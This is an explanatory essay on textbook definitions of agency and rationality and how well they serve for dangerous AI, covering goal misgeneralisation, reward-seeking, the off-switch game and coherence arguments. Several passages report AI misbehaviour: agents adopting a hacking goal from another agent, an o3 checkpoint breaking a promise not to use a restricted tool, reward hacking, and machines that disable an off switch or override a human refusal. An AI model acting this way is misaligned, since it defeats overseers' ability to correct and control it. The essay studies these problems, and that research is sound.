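# Formal definitions of agency and rationality, and how well they serve for dangerous AI agents

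## What do textbooks mean by an agent and by rational action?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A rational agent acts as well as it can, by some given standard, on the information it has. Engineers use these definitions to design systems. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI from doing serious harm, have borrowed them to work out which systems could become dangerous and what those systems would do. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that the first chatbots answered a prompt and stopped, whereas newer systems look things up online, write and run programs, and complete complicated projects.

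*Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) collects several other uses of the word "agent". In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. In industry, "agentic AI" often means software that chains together several calls to a language model. The textbook sense is broader than either.

### Agents, functions and programs

The standard definition comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which more than 1,400 schools have used. It defines an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A person has eyes and ears for sensors, and hands and a voice for actuators. A robot has cameras and motors. Software takes in files, network packets and keystrokes, and acts by writing files, sending packets and displaying output. The environment could in principle be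 the whole universe, but in practice it is the part that affects what the agent perceives and is affected by the agent's actions.

Whatever the sensors pick up at one moment is a percept, and the percept history is everything the agent has perceived so far. An agent's choice can depend on that history and on knowledge built into it, but not on anything it has never perceived. So one can describe its behaviour completely by a function

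$$f: P^* \to A,$$

where $P^*$ is the set of all possible percept histories and $A$ is the set of actions. Russell and Norvig call this the agent function, and they keep it apart from the agent program, which is the code that runs on a physical machine and produces the function.

Their running example is a robotic vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B, each clean or dirty. The sensors report which square the robot is on and whether that square is dirty. The robot can move left, move right, suck, or do nothing. One simple rule is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise go to the other square. The agent function for this rule, written out in full, is a table with one row for every percept history. With four possible percepts, there are $4^t$ histories of length $t$, so a lifetime of ten steps needs 1,398,100 rows. A program can implement the same rule in a few lines because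 the rule depends only on the current percept. A table for chess would need at least $10^{150}$ entries, while the observable universe has fewer than $10^{80}$ atoms. Russell and Norvig regard replacing such tables with smallish programs as the key challenge of AI.

The definition of an agent covers very different programs that can produce the same behaviour, at least over the situations anyone has tried. For example, two automated taxis might both brake when the car in front brakes. One is what the book calls a reflex agent, which only follows a rule linking brake lights to braking. The other is a goal-based agent, which has a model of how the road works and brakes because the model predicts that nothing else will avoid a collision. The two may look alike on an ordinary journey, but to reach a new destination the reflex taxi needs a new set of rules, while the goal-based taxi needs only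 a new goal.

### Rational by which measure?

Someone has to supply a standard for judging whether an agent is doing well. Russell and Norvig call this standard the performance measure, and it gives a score to any sequence of states that the environment goes through. A rational agent is one that, for every possible percept history, selects an available action that it can expect to maximise the measure, given that history and its built-in knowledge.

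Suppose the vacuum cleaner earns one point for each clean square at each time step, over 1,000 steps. It knows the layout but not where the dirt is or where it will start. Clean squares stay clean, and sucking always works. In the worst case, both squares are dirty at the start, so the robot sucks, moves, and sucks again. Counting points after each action, it scores 1, 1, and then 2 on each of the remaining 998 steps, for a total of 1,998. No sequence of actions does better from that start, and the robot also gets the best possible score from every other starting arrangement. The simple rule is therefore rational, because no other rule has a higher expected score, whatever the robot believes about where the dirt is.

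Now charge one point for every move. Once the floor is clean, the robot goes on shuttling between the squares for no reason. It makes 998 moves in all and finishes with 1,000 points, where a robot that stayed put after the second suck would finish with 1,997. Nothing inside the first robot has changed, yet it has gone from rational to badly irrational. (The better robot also needs a memory, because a sensor reading of "square A, clean" does not reveal whether B is clean too.)

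More worryingly, a badly chosen measure can make unwanted behaviour rational. Suppose the designer scores the robot on the amount of dirt it collects in a shift. Russell and Norvig observe that a rational agent can maximise this by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. In the two-square world, a robot that only cleans collects two loads, while one that alternates between sucking and dumping collects 500 in 1,000 steps. Under the clean-floor measure, the dumping robot would earn only 500 points if it never cleaned the second square, compared with 1,998 for the robot that only cleans. Russell and Norvig advise basing the measure on what one wants to be true of the environment, not on how one thinks the agent should behave.

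The measure also has to score the environment, not the agent's opinion of it. *Intelligent Agents*, the third edition's version of the chapter, explains that an agent scored on its own view of its success could reach perfect rationality by deluding itself. It compares this to people who decide, after failing to win a Nobel Prize, that they never wanted one.

Rationality in this sense depends on expected results, not actual ones. Someone who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door falling off an airliner did nothing irrational. But Russell and Norvig do count it as irrational to step into a busy road without looking, even though the person has no percept of the approaching lorry, because crossing blind is too risky and looking first was an available action. Their definition therefore requires an agent to gather information and learn from it. The sphex wasp fails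 to learn in this way. It drags a caterpillar to its burrow and goes in to check that all is well. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches in the meantime, the wasp drags it back and checks the burrow again, and it will do so dozens of times.

### Policies and expected utility

The mathematical model behind this is a partially observable Markov decision process, which Levine sets out. Time runs in steps from 1 to $N$. At step $t$ the world is in some state $z_t$, which the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an observation $x_t$, a noisy and incomplete function of that state, and takes an action $a_t$. The world then moves to a new state $z_{t+1}$, which depends on the old state, the action and chance. "Markov" means that, given the old state and the action, the new state does not depend on anything earlier.

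The agent has a world-model, its account of how the environment works. One part, $p$, gives the probability of each starting state and of each observation in each state. The other, $T(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$, gives the probability of each next state after each action. The agent also has a policy $\pi(a \mid h)$, a rule that gives a probability for each action after every history $h$ of observations and actions. (An agent function is a policy without the randomness.) Once the policy is fixed, the world-model assigns a probability to every complete course of events $\tau$:

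$$Q_\pi(\tau) = p(z_1)\,p(x_1 \mid z_1)\,\pi(a_1 \mid h_1)\prod_{t=2}^{N} T(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\,p(x_t \mid z_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid h_t).$$

This is just multiplication along the way: the chance of the first state, times the chance of each observation and each action, times the chance of each move to the next state. Last comes a utility function $u(\tau)$, which gives each course of events a number, higher for those the agent prefers. The rule for a rational agent is to choose the policy with the highest expected utility, the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities:

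$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \sum_\tau Q_\pi(\tau)\,u(\tau).$$

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker who can take an umbrella or leave it at home when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it means staying dry but having to carry it, which is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it is worth 0 if the walker gets wet and 10 if the walker stays dry with free hands. That comes to $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$ on average, so the walker should take the umbrella.

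That is a choice between actions, without any observation. To get a choice between policies, let the walker look at the sky first, and suppose that clouds show on 90% of the days when it will rain and on 20% of the days when it will not. There are now four policies that involve no randomness:

| Policy | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 1 × 5 | 5 |
| Never take it | 0.4 × 10 | 4 |
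| Take it only if there are clouds | 0.62 × 5 + 0.32 × 10 | 6.3 |
| Take it only if the sky is clear | 0.38 × 5 + 0.08 × 10 | 2.7 |

The third policy has the highest expected utility. The walker revises the probability of rain using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence. It rises from 0.6 to about 0.87 if the walker sees clouds and falls to about 0.16 if the sky is clear. Looking up adds 1.3 units of expected utility, which illustrates the textbook's point about looking before crossing the road.

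The sizes of the utilities matter, not only their order. In the example of the walker who does not look up, the encyclopedia changes the three utilities from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8. The ranking of the outcomes stays the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should now leave it. Knowing only how an agent ranks outcomes is therefore not enough to predict which risks it will take.

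The designer chooses the performance measure, which is external to the agent. Russell and Norvig describe a utility function as essentially an internalised version of that measure, so an agent that maximises its utility is rational by the external standard only if the two agree. An agent can also be rational without containing a utility function, as the vacuum cleaner is. But Russell and Norvig hold that any rational agent must behave as if it had a utility function and were maximising that function's expected value, a result that rests on axioms about preferences.

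### How much counts as an agent

Textbook definitions of an agent exclude very little. *Agents Situated in Environments*, from another AI textbook, classes a heater's thermostat as an agent because it senses the world, turns the heater on or off, and has embedded preferences that it need not know about. *Introduction to Intelligent Agents* (Gini, 2017) notes that every program is an agent if the environment is whatever provides input and receives output. Requiring goals as well narrows the definition less than one might hope. Benthall and Clark argue that ordinary chatbots already meet the classic definition of an intelligent agent, since developers train them on users' approval and so push them towards maximising it.

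Russell and Norvig call the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems" and don't expect it to settle, for every object, whether that object is an agent. They say one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but this would hardly help anyone understand it. In their view, AI deals with one end of a spectrum, where the machines have substantial computing resources and the decisions are not trivial.

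This defence works for an engineer, who already knows what the machine is for and can take up the agent view whenever it helps. It is much less useful to someone examining a trained neural network to find out whether it has aims of its own, because that person is trying to learn whether the agent view fits. Russell and Norvig get closer to an answer later in the chapter, when they ask when an automated taxi should treat another vehicle as an agent rather than a mere object, like a leaf in the wind. They say it depends on whether the vehicle's behaviour "is best described as maximizing a performance measure" whose value depends on what the taxi does. A thermostat might well fail this test, but applying the test requires some way of deciding which description is best.

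### Dangerous agents, and four tests for a definition

For safety purposes, a dangerous agent is a system that competently pursues an outcome people do not want and is hard to stop. This definition excludes many machines that can hurt people. Levine describes a drone that could deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and adds that even the pizza drone is unsafe if its map mislabels a motorway as the customer's address. That drone is not competently pursuing anything bad, and its operator can ground it. A July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, comes closer to this definition. Hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site, which they got from another AI agent and not from any human. The textbook account of rationality does not exclude such a system, because a rational agent will hack the site if that is what its performance measure rewards.

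Four tests determine whether a definition of agency or rationality is useful against this kind of danger. The first, identification, is whether the definition includes the systems that are agents and excludes those that are not. The thermostat and the calculator are already difficult cases for this test.

A definition is realistic if an actual machine could meet it. Russell and Norvig concede that computational complexity usually makes perfect rationality infeasible. Levine considers the expected-utility picture seriously flawed in this respect because it assumes unlimited computing power, enough to revise every belief exactly and search through exponentially many possible futures.

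A definition passes the test of prediction if an observer who knows that a system satisfies it can predict something about what the system will do. An observer who knows only that a vacuum cleaner is rational can't predict whether it will clean the floor or dump dirt on it without also knowing the measure by which it is judged. Even when the preferences are known, expected utility theory can predict wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory makes faulty predictions about people in many real choices, though this does not settle how people ought to choose.

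The last issue is measurement, or whether anyone can check the definition against an existing system. Russell and Norvig suggest that one could in principle reconstruct an agent's whole agent function by trying every percept history and recording what the agent does. For a chess program, that record would have $10^{150}$ entries. Any practical check therefore has to rely on a tiny sample of the agent's behaviour or on what is inside its program.

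## Whose objective does a textbook agent pursue?

An agent's designer defines the performance measure, but a dangerous system does harm by pursuing the objective it acts on. In a system that learns, this objective can differ from both what the designer wants and the reward the designer uses in training.

In reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, the system tries out actions, a scoring rule gives it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Sometimes the scoring rule fails to capture what the designer wants, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls goal misspecification. In one experiment it describes, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were correct, without making them correct more often. Goal misgeneralisation is a separate problem, in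 which the system learns the wrong goal from its training even when the scoring rule is correct.

### Keys and chests

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play a maze game with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key, and the agent earned reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that grabbed every key did well. The researchers then moved the agent to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it started trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory, in the corner of the screen, and continued for the rest of the game.

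The reward matched the designers' goal, which was for the agent to open chests. But the training mazes hardly distinguished that goal from collecting keys. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) revisits the game and finds that in most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that values only chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values keys takes long detours. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it comes across them more often than it opens chests, which makes keys an easier goal to learn.

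They also give a formal definition, which separates this failure from plain incompetence. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and yet, on average, its course of behaviour $\tau$ satisfies

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

The left side is the probability of that behaviour if the system is pursuing some reward function, averaged over possible reward functions. The right side is its probability if the system is a device following a fixed rule, averaged over possible rules. In a small grid world, a policy that went to where the goal used to be was classed as an agent with probability 0.9999. For a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed, the probability was only 0.07. The distinction matters for safety because an incompetent system can only cause accidents, while a competent one can use its abilities to bring about very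 bad states.

Even "the goal of the system" can be too simple a phrase, because parts of the same system can have different goals. In another of their games, the agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. The agent had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent stood against the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it and kept going right in all 114 trials. The actor was therefore heading right while the critic gave the highest value to being at the wall, and neither matched the designers' goal of getting the coin.

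### Does a trained agent seek reward?

Levine warns that the agent often does not want the reward itself, and cites a 2022 argument by the AI researcher Alex Turner. Turner argues that reward is a number the training algorithm uses to adjust the network. When reward arrives, the algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to the actions before it. If those computations were about chests, chest-seeking gets stronger. The process doesn't require the network to have a concept of reward, let alone to prefer reward to chests. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably goes with reward in training. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly care about things like food and love.

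The argument is weaker for language models. They have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts, so they already have thoughts about reward that the algorithm can strengthen. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether this happens, using several versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. One copy read that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy read the reverse. They then gave each copy a task that it could not finish without a restricted tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

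A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's honesty thus came to depend much more on what it had read about the grader as training went on. The test cannot show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. But training here produced something close to a reward-seeker, so Turner's argument is best read as a claim that training need not produce one.

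Other language models learn cruder goals. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was A. Every training example was factually and logically sound, but the model learned to pursue the answer's position rather than its content.

An observer who knows only the reward therefore can't tell whether the system will pursue chests, keys, the letter A or the grader's approval. Knowing the whole training history may help. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects in a maze, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then had a second round of training, usually with a different object. Brown and Young tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded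 which it reached first. Although the agents had never been trained to choose between objects, their choices were regular enough that one score per object for each agent predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape tended to matter more than colour, and agents often kept goals from the first round after the second. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts these preferences from the training history with good accuracy. So far this has been done only for small mazes, and Levine considers a theory that could do it for AI systems in general an important goal for safety research.

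### A machine that is unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook, has a different objection to its picture of a rational machine as one that optimises a fixed, fully known objective. He calls this the "standard model" of AI, and considers it a mistake for powerful systems because people cannot write down their objectives correctly. Such a machine also has a reason to resist correction. Because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", as Russell puts it, a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off.

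*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out the three principles of his revision. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper Russell co-wrote, put this idea into mathematics. A machine is considering an action whose value $U$ to a human it does not know. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Suppose $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which it is:

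| Machine's choice | If $U = +10$ (0.6) | If $U = -10$ (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring wins because the human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. This holds for any probabilities. A perfectly informed, rational human turns $U$ into $\max(U, 0)$, which is never less than $U$ and never less than 0. Its average therefore can't be less than the average of $U$ or less than 0, which means that

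$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0).$$

The inequality is strict whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. In the example, deferring gains 4 more than the next best choice.

The result depends on the machine treating the human's decision as evidence. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 1, and the machine would do better to act. The result also depends on the machine being uncertain about what the human wants. A machine that is sure the action is worth +10, and that expects the human to block it wrongly one time in twenty, gets 9.5 by deferring and 10 by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine with no uncertainty about the human's preferences has no reason to defer unless the human is perfectly rational. They don't think a machine should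 always defer, though. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

### Why deference is not guaranteed

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, replies that the machine might not value learning what people want, or might not expect to learn it accurately. The worry about accuracy is easier to put into numbers. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, perhaps through lying, self-deception or a noisy microphone. Deferring is then worth

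$$0.6(1-\varepsilon)\times 10 - 0.4\,\varepsilon\times 10 = 6 - 10\varepsilon.$$

This beats acting at once, which is worth 2, as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.4. So with these numbers, the human can be wrong almost 40% of the time and the machine will still defer.

Suppose instead that the machine is 99% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is then worth 9.8 and deferring is worth $9.9 - 10\varepsilon$, so the machine acts without asking if the human's error rate is above 1%. In general, when gains and losses are equal in size and the machine favours acting, it defers only if the human's chance of answering wrongly is smaller than its own chance of being wrong. In a similar example from Neth, about booking a hotel, the machine stops deferring at an error rate of about 1.2%.

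Such a machine may accept human input as long as it keeps the final decision. If it is 99% sure that an action is good and the human errs 2% of the time, then after a "no" it still assigns about a 67% chance that the action is good, and it goes ahead. This is sensible if the machine's initial confidence is justified, but alarming otherwise. Neth points out that the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying the right reward, but they now have to give the machine the right initial beliefs about human preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

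What about a machine that does not value learning? For one that maximises expected utility and revises its beliefs by Bayes's rule, free information never makes the expected result worse. Neth notes that other decision rules lack this guarantee, including rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes. One such rule starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of its probability. With a perfectly informed human, a machine using this rule defers like any other, because deferring is at least as good as the alternatives whatever $U$ turns out to be. But suppose the human errs 30% of the time in the original 0.6 and 0.4 case. The result is −10 with probability 0.12, at least 0 with probability 0.88, and +10 with probability 0.42, so deferring scores

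$$-10 + 10\times 0.88^2 + 10\times 0.42^2 \approx -0.5.$$

Acting at once scores −2.8 and switching off scores 0. The cautious machine therefore shuts itself down without asking, even though an expected-utility maximiser would defer for an expected value of 3. In this example, at least, the machine's failure is not the kind people fear.

A machine might also doubt that it will revise its beliefs correctly, which Neth considers reasonable because exact revision is computationally intractable. If it expects to do the opposite of what the human's answer warrants with probability $\varepsilon$, the calculation is the same as for a human who errs. To stop deferring to the human, it would need to expect this 40% of the time in the original case, but only 1% of the time when it is 99% sure. Neth's objection is therefore strongest for confident machines, which is worrying because people would want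 to switch off a confident machine that is wrong about human preferences.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the off-switch result applies only to an AI already trying to optimise a human's utility, and that producing such an AI is a difficult open problem. The keys-and-chests agent illustrates why. A designer could reward a system for serving human preferences under uncertainty and still get one that pursues something else that merely coincided with this in training. Russell's revision describes a better objective but does not explain how to train a system to have it.

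### Can a reward express every goal?

So far the designer's wishes have appeared as a utility or a reward, a single number to maximise. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a number received over time. They don't reject it outright, but they want researchers to know what it assumes. They also object that the field has standard mathematical models of an environment, such as the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent. Their other objection is to treating learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop, when it could be continual adaptation.

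Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out those assumptions exactly. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories. The preferences must satisfy four classic conditions from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
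- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These are enough if the reward can depend on the whole history. Reinforcement learning normally uses a reward that depends only on the latest experience, and this requires a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Adding the same experience $t$ to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. They prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some utility function represents them and satisfies

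$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with $t$ placed before it, $r(t)$ is the reward for $t$, and the empty history has utility 0.

A modest goal can break the fifth condition. Suppose someone wants exactly one cup of coffee, so that one cup is better than none and better than two. Let $c$ be the experience of delivering a cup, which is the same each time. One cup has utility $r(c)$, which must be positive. Two cups have utility $r(c) + \gamma(c)\,r(c)$, which can't be less than $r(c)$, so no reward of this kind can make two cups worse than one. The designer can avoid this problem by letting the agent see how many cups it has delivered, because the second delivery is then a different experience. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues suggest richer languages for goals that extend over time, such as temporal logic, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*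 (2024).

Some of the classic conditions are also open to dispute. Abel and colleagues note that completeness rules out goals involving incomparable values, such as, perhaps, happiness and justice, and that independence rules out some attitudes to risk.

Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to goals held by a designer rather than by the learning agent. If the designer's preferences meet the theorem's conditions, some reward expresses them. But an agent trained on that reward may still learn to pursue something else, as the key collector did even though its reward was correct from the start.

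## Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

An agent may have preferences of its own, whatever its designer wanted. Russell and Norvig claim that rational agents behave like expected-utility maximisers. If this also holds for any sufficiently capable AI, we can predict something about such systems before they exist. This broader claim combines a theorem from the 1940s, which nobody disputes, with a much more disputed argument that capable agents will meet the theorem's conditions.

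### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is any option that gives each possible outcome a probability, and a certain outcome counts as one too. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, or axioms, came up earlier as assumptions about a designer's goals. They are easier to judge next to someone who breaks them:

| Axiom | What it requires | Someone who breaks it |
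|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equal | A student who can't rank medicine against music, even if one of them pays slightly more |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | A coffee drinker who can't taste one extra lump of sugar, so is indifferent between one lump and two and between two and three, but prefers three to one |
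| Continuity | No outcome matters so much that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else | A person who would refuse any risk of death, however small, in exchange for a fortune |
| Independence | A part that two lotteries share makes no difference to which is better | Many people in the Allais choices, described below |

The coffee drinker comes from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of the axioms. The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when

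$$\sum_o p_X(o)\,u(o) \ge \sum_o p_Y(o)\,u(o).$$

Here $p_X(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ in lottery X. The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for the same temperatures. The agent doesn't have to calculate anything, because the utilities only summarise its preferences.

The theorem is an equivalence, so it gives nobody a reason to satisfy the axioms. For that, philosophers usually turn to money pumps.

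### How circular preferences cost money

Gustafsson imagines someone in 1955 with an offer of a full professorship at \$5,000 a year. This person would rather be an assistant professor at \$6,000, which pays much more. They prefer an associate professorship at \$5,500 to the assistant one because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and they prefer the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. A corrupt dean charges \$20 for each swap. After three swaps, the candidate has the original contract and \$60 less, and the dean can start again.

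A candidate who foresees the whole scheme can escape it by buying the assistant professorship and stopping there. So Gustafsson describes another pump that works even on people who plan ahead. Applied to the same three jobs, the dean first offers to leave the candidate alone in return for \$20. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers the associate professorship for free, and if the candidate refuses that too, the assistant professorship for free.

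The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would give up the full professorship for the assistant one. Refusing the associate post would therefore leave the candidate as an assistant professor, so they would accept it. The first choice is then between a full professorship for \$20 and an associate professorship. The candidate pays the \$20, although they could have kept the same job for free by refusing every offer.

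### The coherence argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, applied this kind of reasoning to machines. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an online encyclopedia article, repeats Omohundro's example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. This person will waste a lot of money on taxis. The general argument uses the idea of a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none:

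1. Unless one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, one can represent sufficiently advanced AI systems as maximising expected utility.

Writers who use the argument often add that such systems would seek power and resist shutdown.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) replied that no theorem establishes the first premise. *There are no coherence theorems* reviews the theorems that people usually cite. Those of Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey derive a utility function from axioms about preferences, without reference to exploitation or dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Cox's theorem is also about belief. The complete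 class theorem comes closest, since it shows that the undominated policies are the ones that maximise expected utility under some assignment of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Money-pump arguments do connect the axioms to losses, but Thornley does not consider them theorems because they need substantive assumptions that might not hold for a real AI.

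Many readers disliked the title *There are no coherence theorems*. One commenter preferred Yudkowsky's looser definition, on which a coherence theorem shows that an agent that isn't self-defeating in some sense is coherent in some way. Another compared the title to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because one rejects the assumptions of Arrow's theorem. Thornley answers that people can define "coherence theorem" however they like, but that on any definition, either the theorem the argument needs doesn't exist or the theorem that does exist doesn't support the conclusion. The commenters have a point about the title, but Thornley is right about the argument, because none of the theorems shows that an agent with incomplete preferences must lose anything.

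### Preferences with gaps

An agent that has to choose will choose something, but its preferences can still be incomplete, because lacking a preference is not always the same as being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of \$10 will prefer either pot as soon as it contains an extra dollar. But a person might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none if the egg comes with a dollar. A lack of preference that survives a small improvement to one side is called a preferential gap.

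Gaps seem to make an agent exploitable. Call the egg A, the egg minus a dollar A−, and the album B. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A and faces this decision tree:

- Keep A, and end with A.
- Swap A for B, and then either
  - keep B, and end with B, or
  - swap B for A−, and end with A−.

The agent has no preference against either swap. If it makes both, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

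However, its preferences never force it to make both trades. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up A refuses A− and keeps the album. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it has none between A− and B.

Thornley argues that this policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness and never conflicts with the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. A conflict would arise if the policy excluded B for being worse than A, but the agent preferred B to C. C would then also be worse than A, so every remaining option would be worse than one the agent gave up. An agent that looked ahead would never have got into this position.

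The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will face, and that it can predict its own later choices. The policy also requires the agent to remember what it has turned down and take that into account.

Gustafsson rejects this last requirement. Once A is gone, it is a sunk cost, and only the options still available should guide a rational choice. On this view the agent has to protect itself earlier, by refusing to swap A for B in the first place. But Gustafsson then turns the agent's caution against it. Suppose it holds the egg and receives these offers one at a time. Accepting any of them ends the process:

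1. Keep the egg for \$1.
2. Keep the egg for \$2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay \$1.

The agent could keep the egg for free by refusing all four offers. But it might either accept or refuse the fourth, so refusing the third risks paying \$1 for the album and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to a free album. A cautious agent therefore accepts the third offer. This means that at the second offer it is choosing between the egg for \$2 and the free album, and it might choose either. Refusing the first offer then risks paying \$2 for the egg and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the egg for \$1, so a cautious agent accepts the first offer and pays the dollar.

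An agent with Thornley's policy would pay nothing. After refusing a free album it won't pay for one, and after refusing to pay \$1 for the egg it won't pay \$2. The disagreement is therefore about whether a choice may depend on options that are no longer available. Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, and may be right that ideally rational agents ignore such options. But the coherence argument is meant to predict how machines will behave. A computer can easily keep a list of refused offers, and an AI that does so won't lose the dollar, whether or not its policy is rational.

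### Attitudes to risk

Independence has its own critics. In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices like these:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | \$1 million for certain | 89% chance of \$1 million, 10% chance of \$5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of \$1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of \$5 million, otherwise nothing |

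Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of \$5 million in the second. No utility function fits both answers. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first answer requires

$$u(1) > 0.89\,u(1) + 0.10\,u(5), \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5),$$

and the second requires the opposite. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share. It pays \$1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence says that this shared part should make no difference.

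The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), argues that people who choose this way may be perfectly rational. In Buchak's theory an agent has utilities, probabilities and also a risk function $r$, which determines how much weight it gives to a chance of doing better. With the outcomes in order from the worst, $x_1$, to the best, $x_n$, the value of a lottery is

$$u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(x_i \text{ or better})\big)\,\big[u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\big].$$

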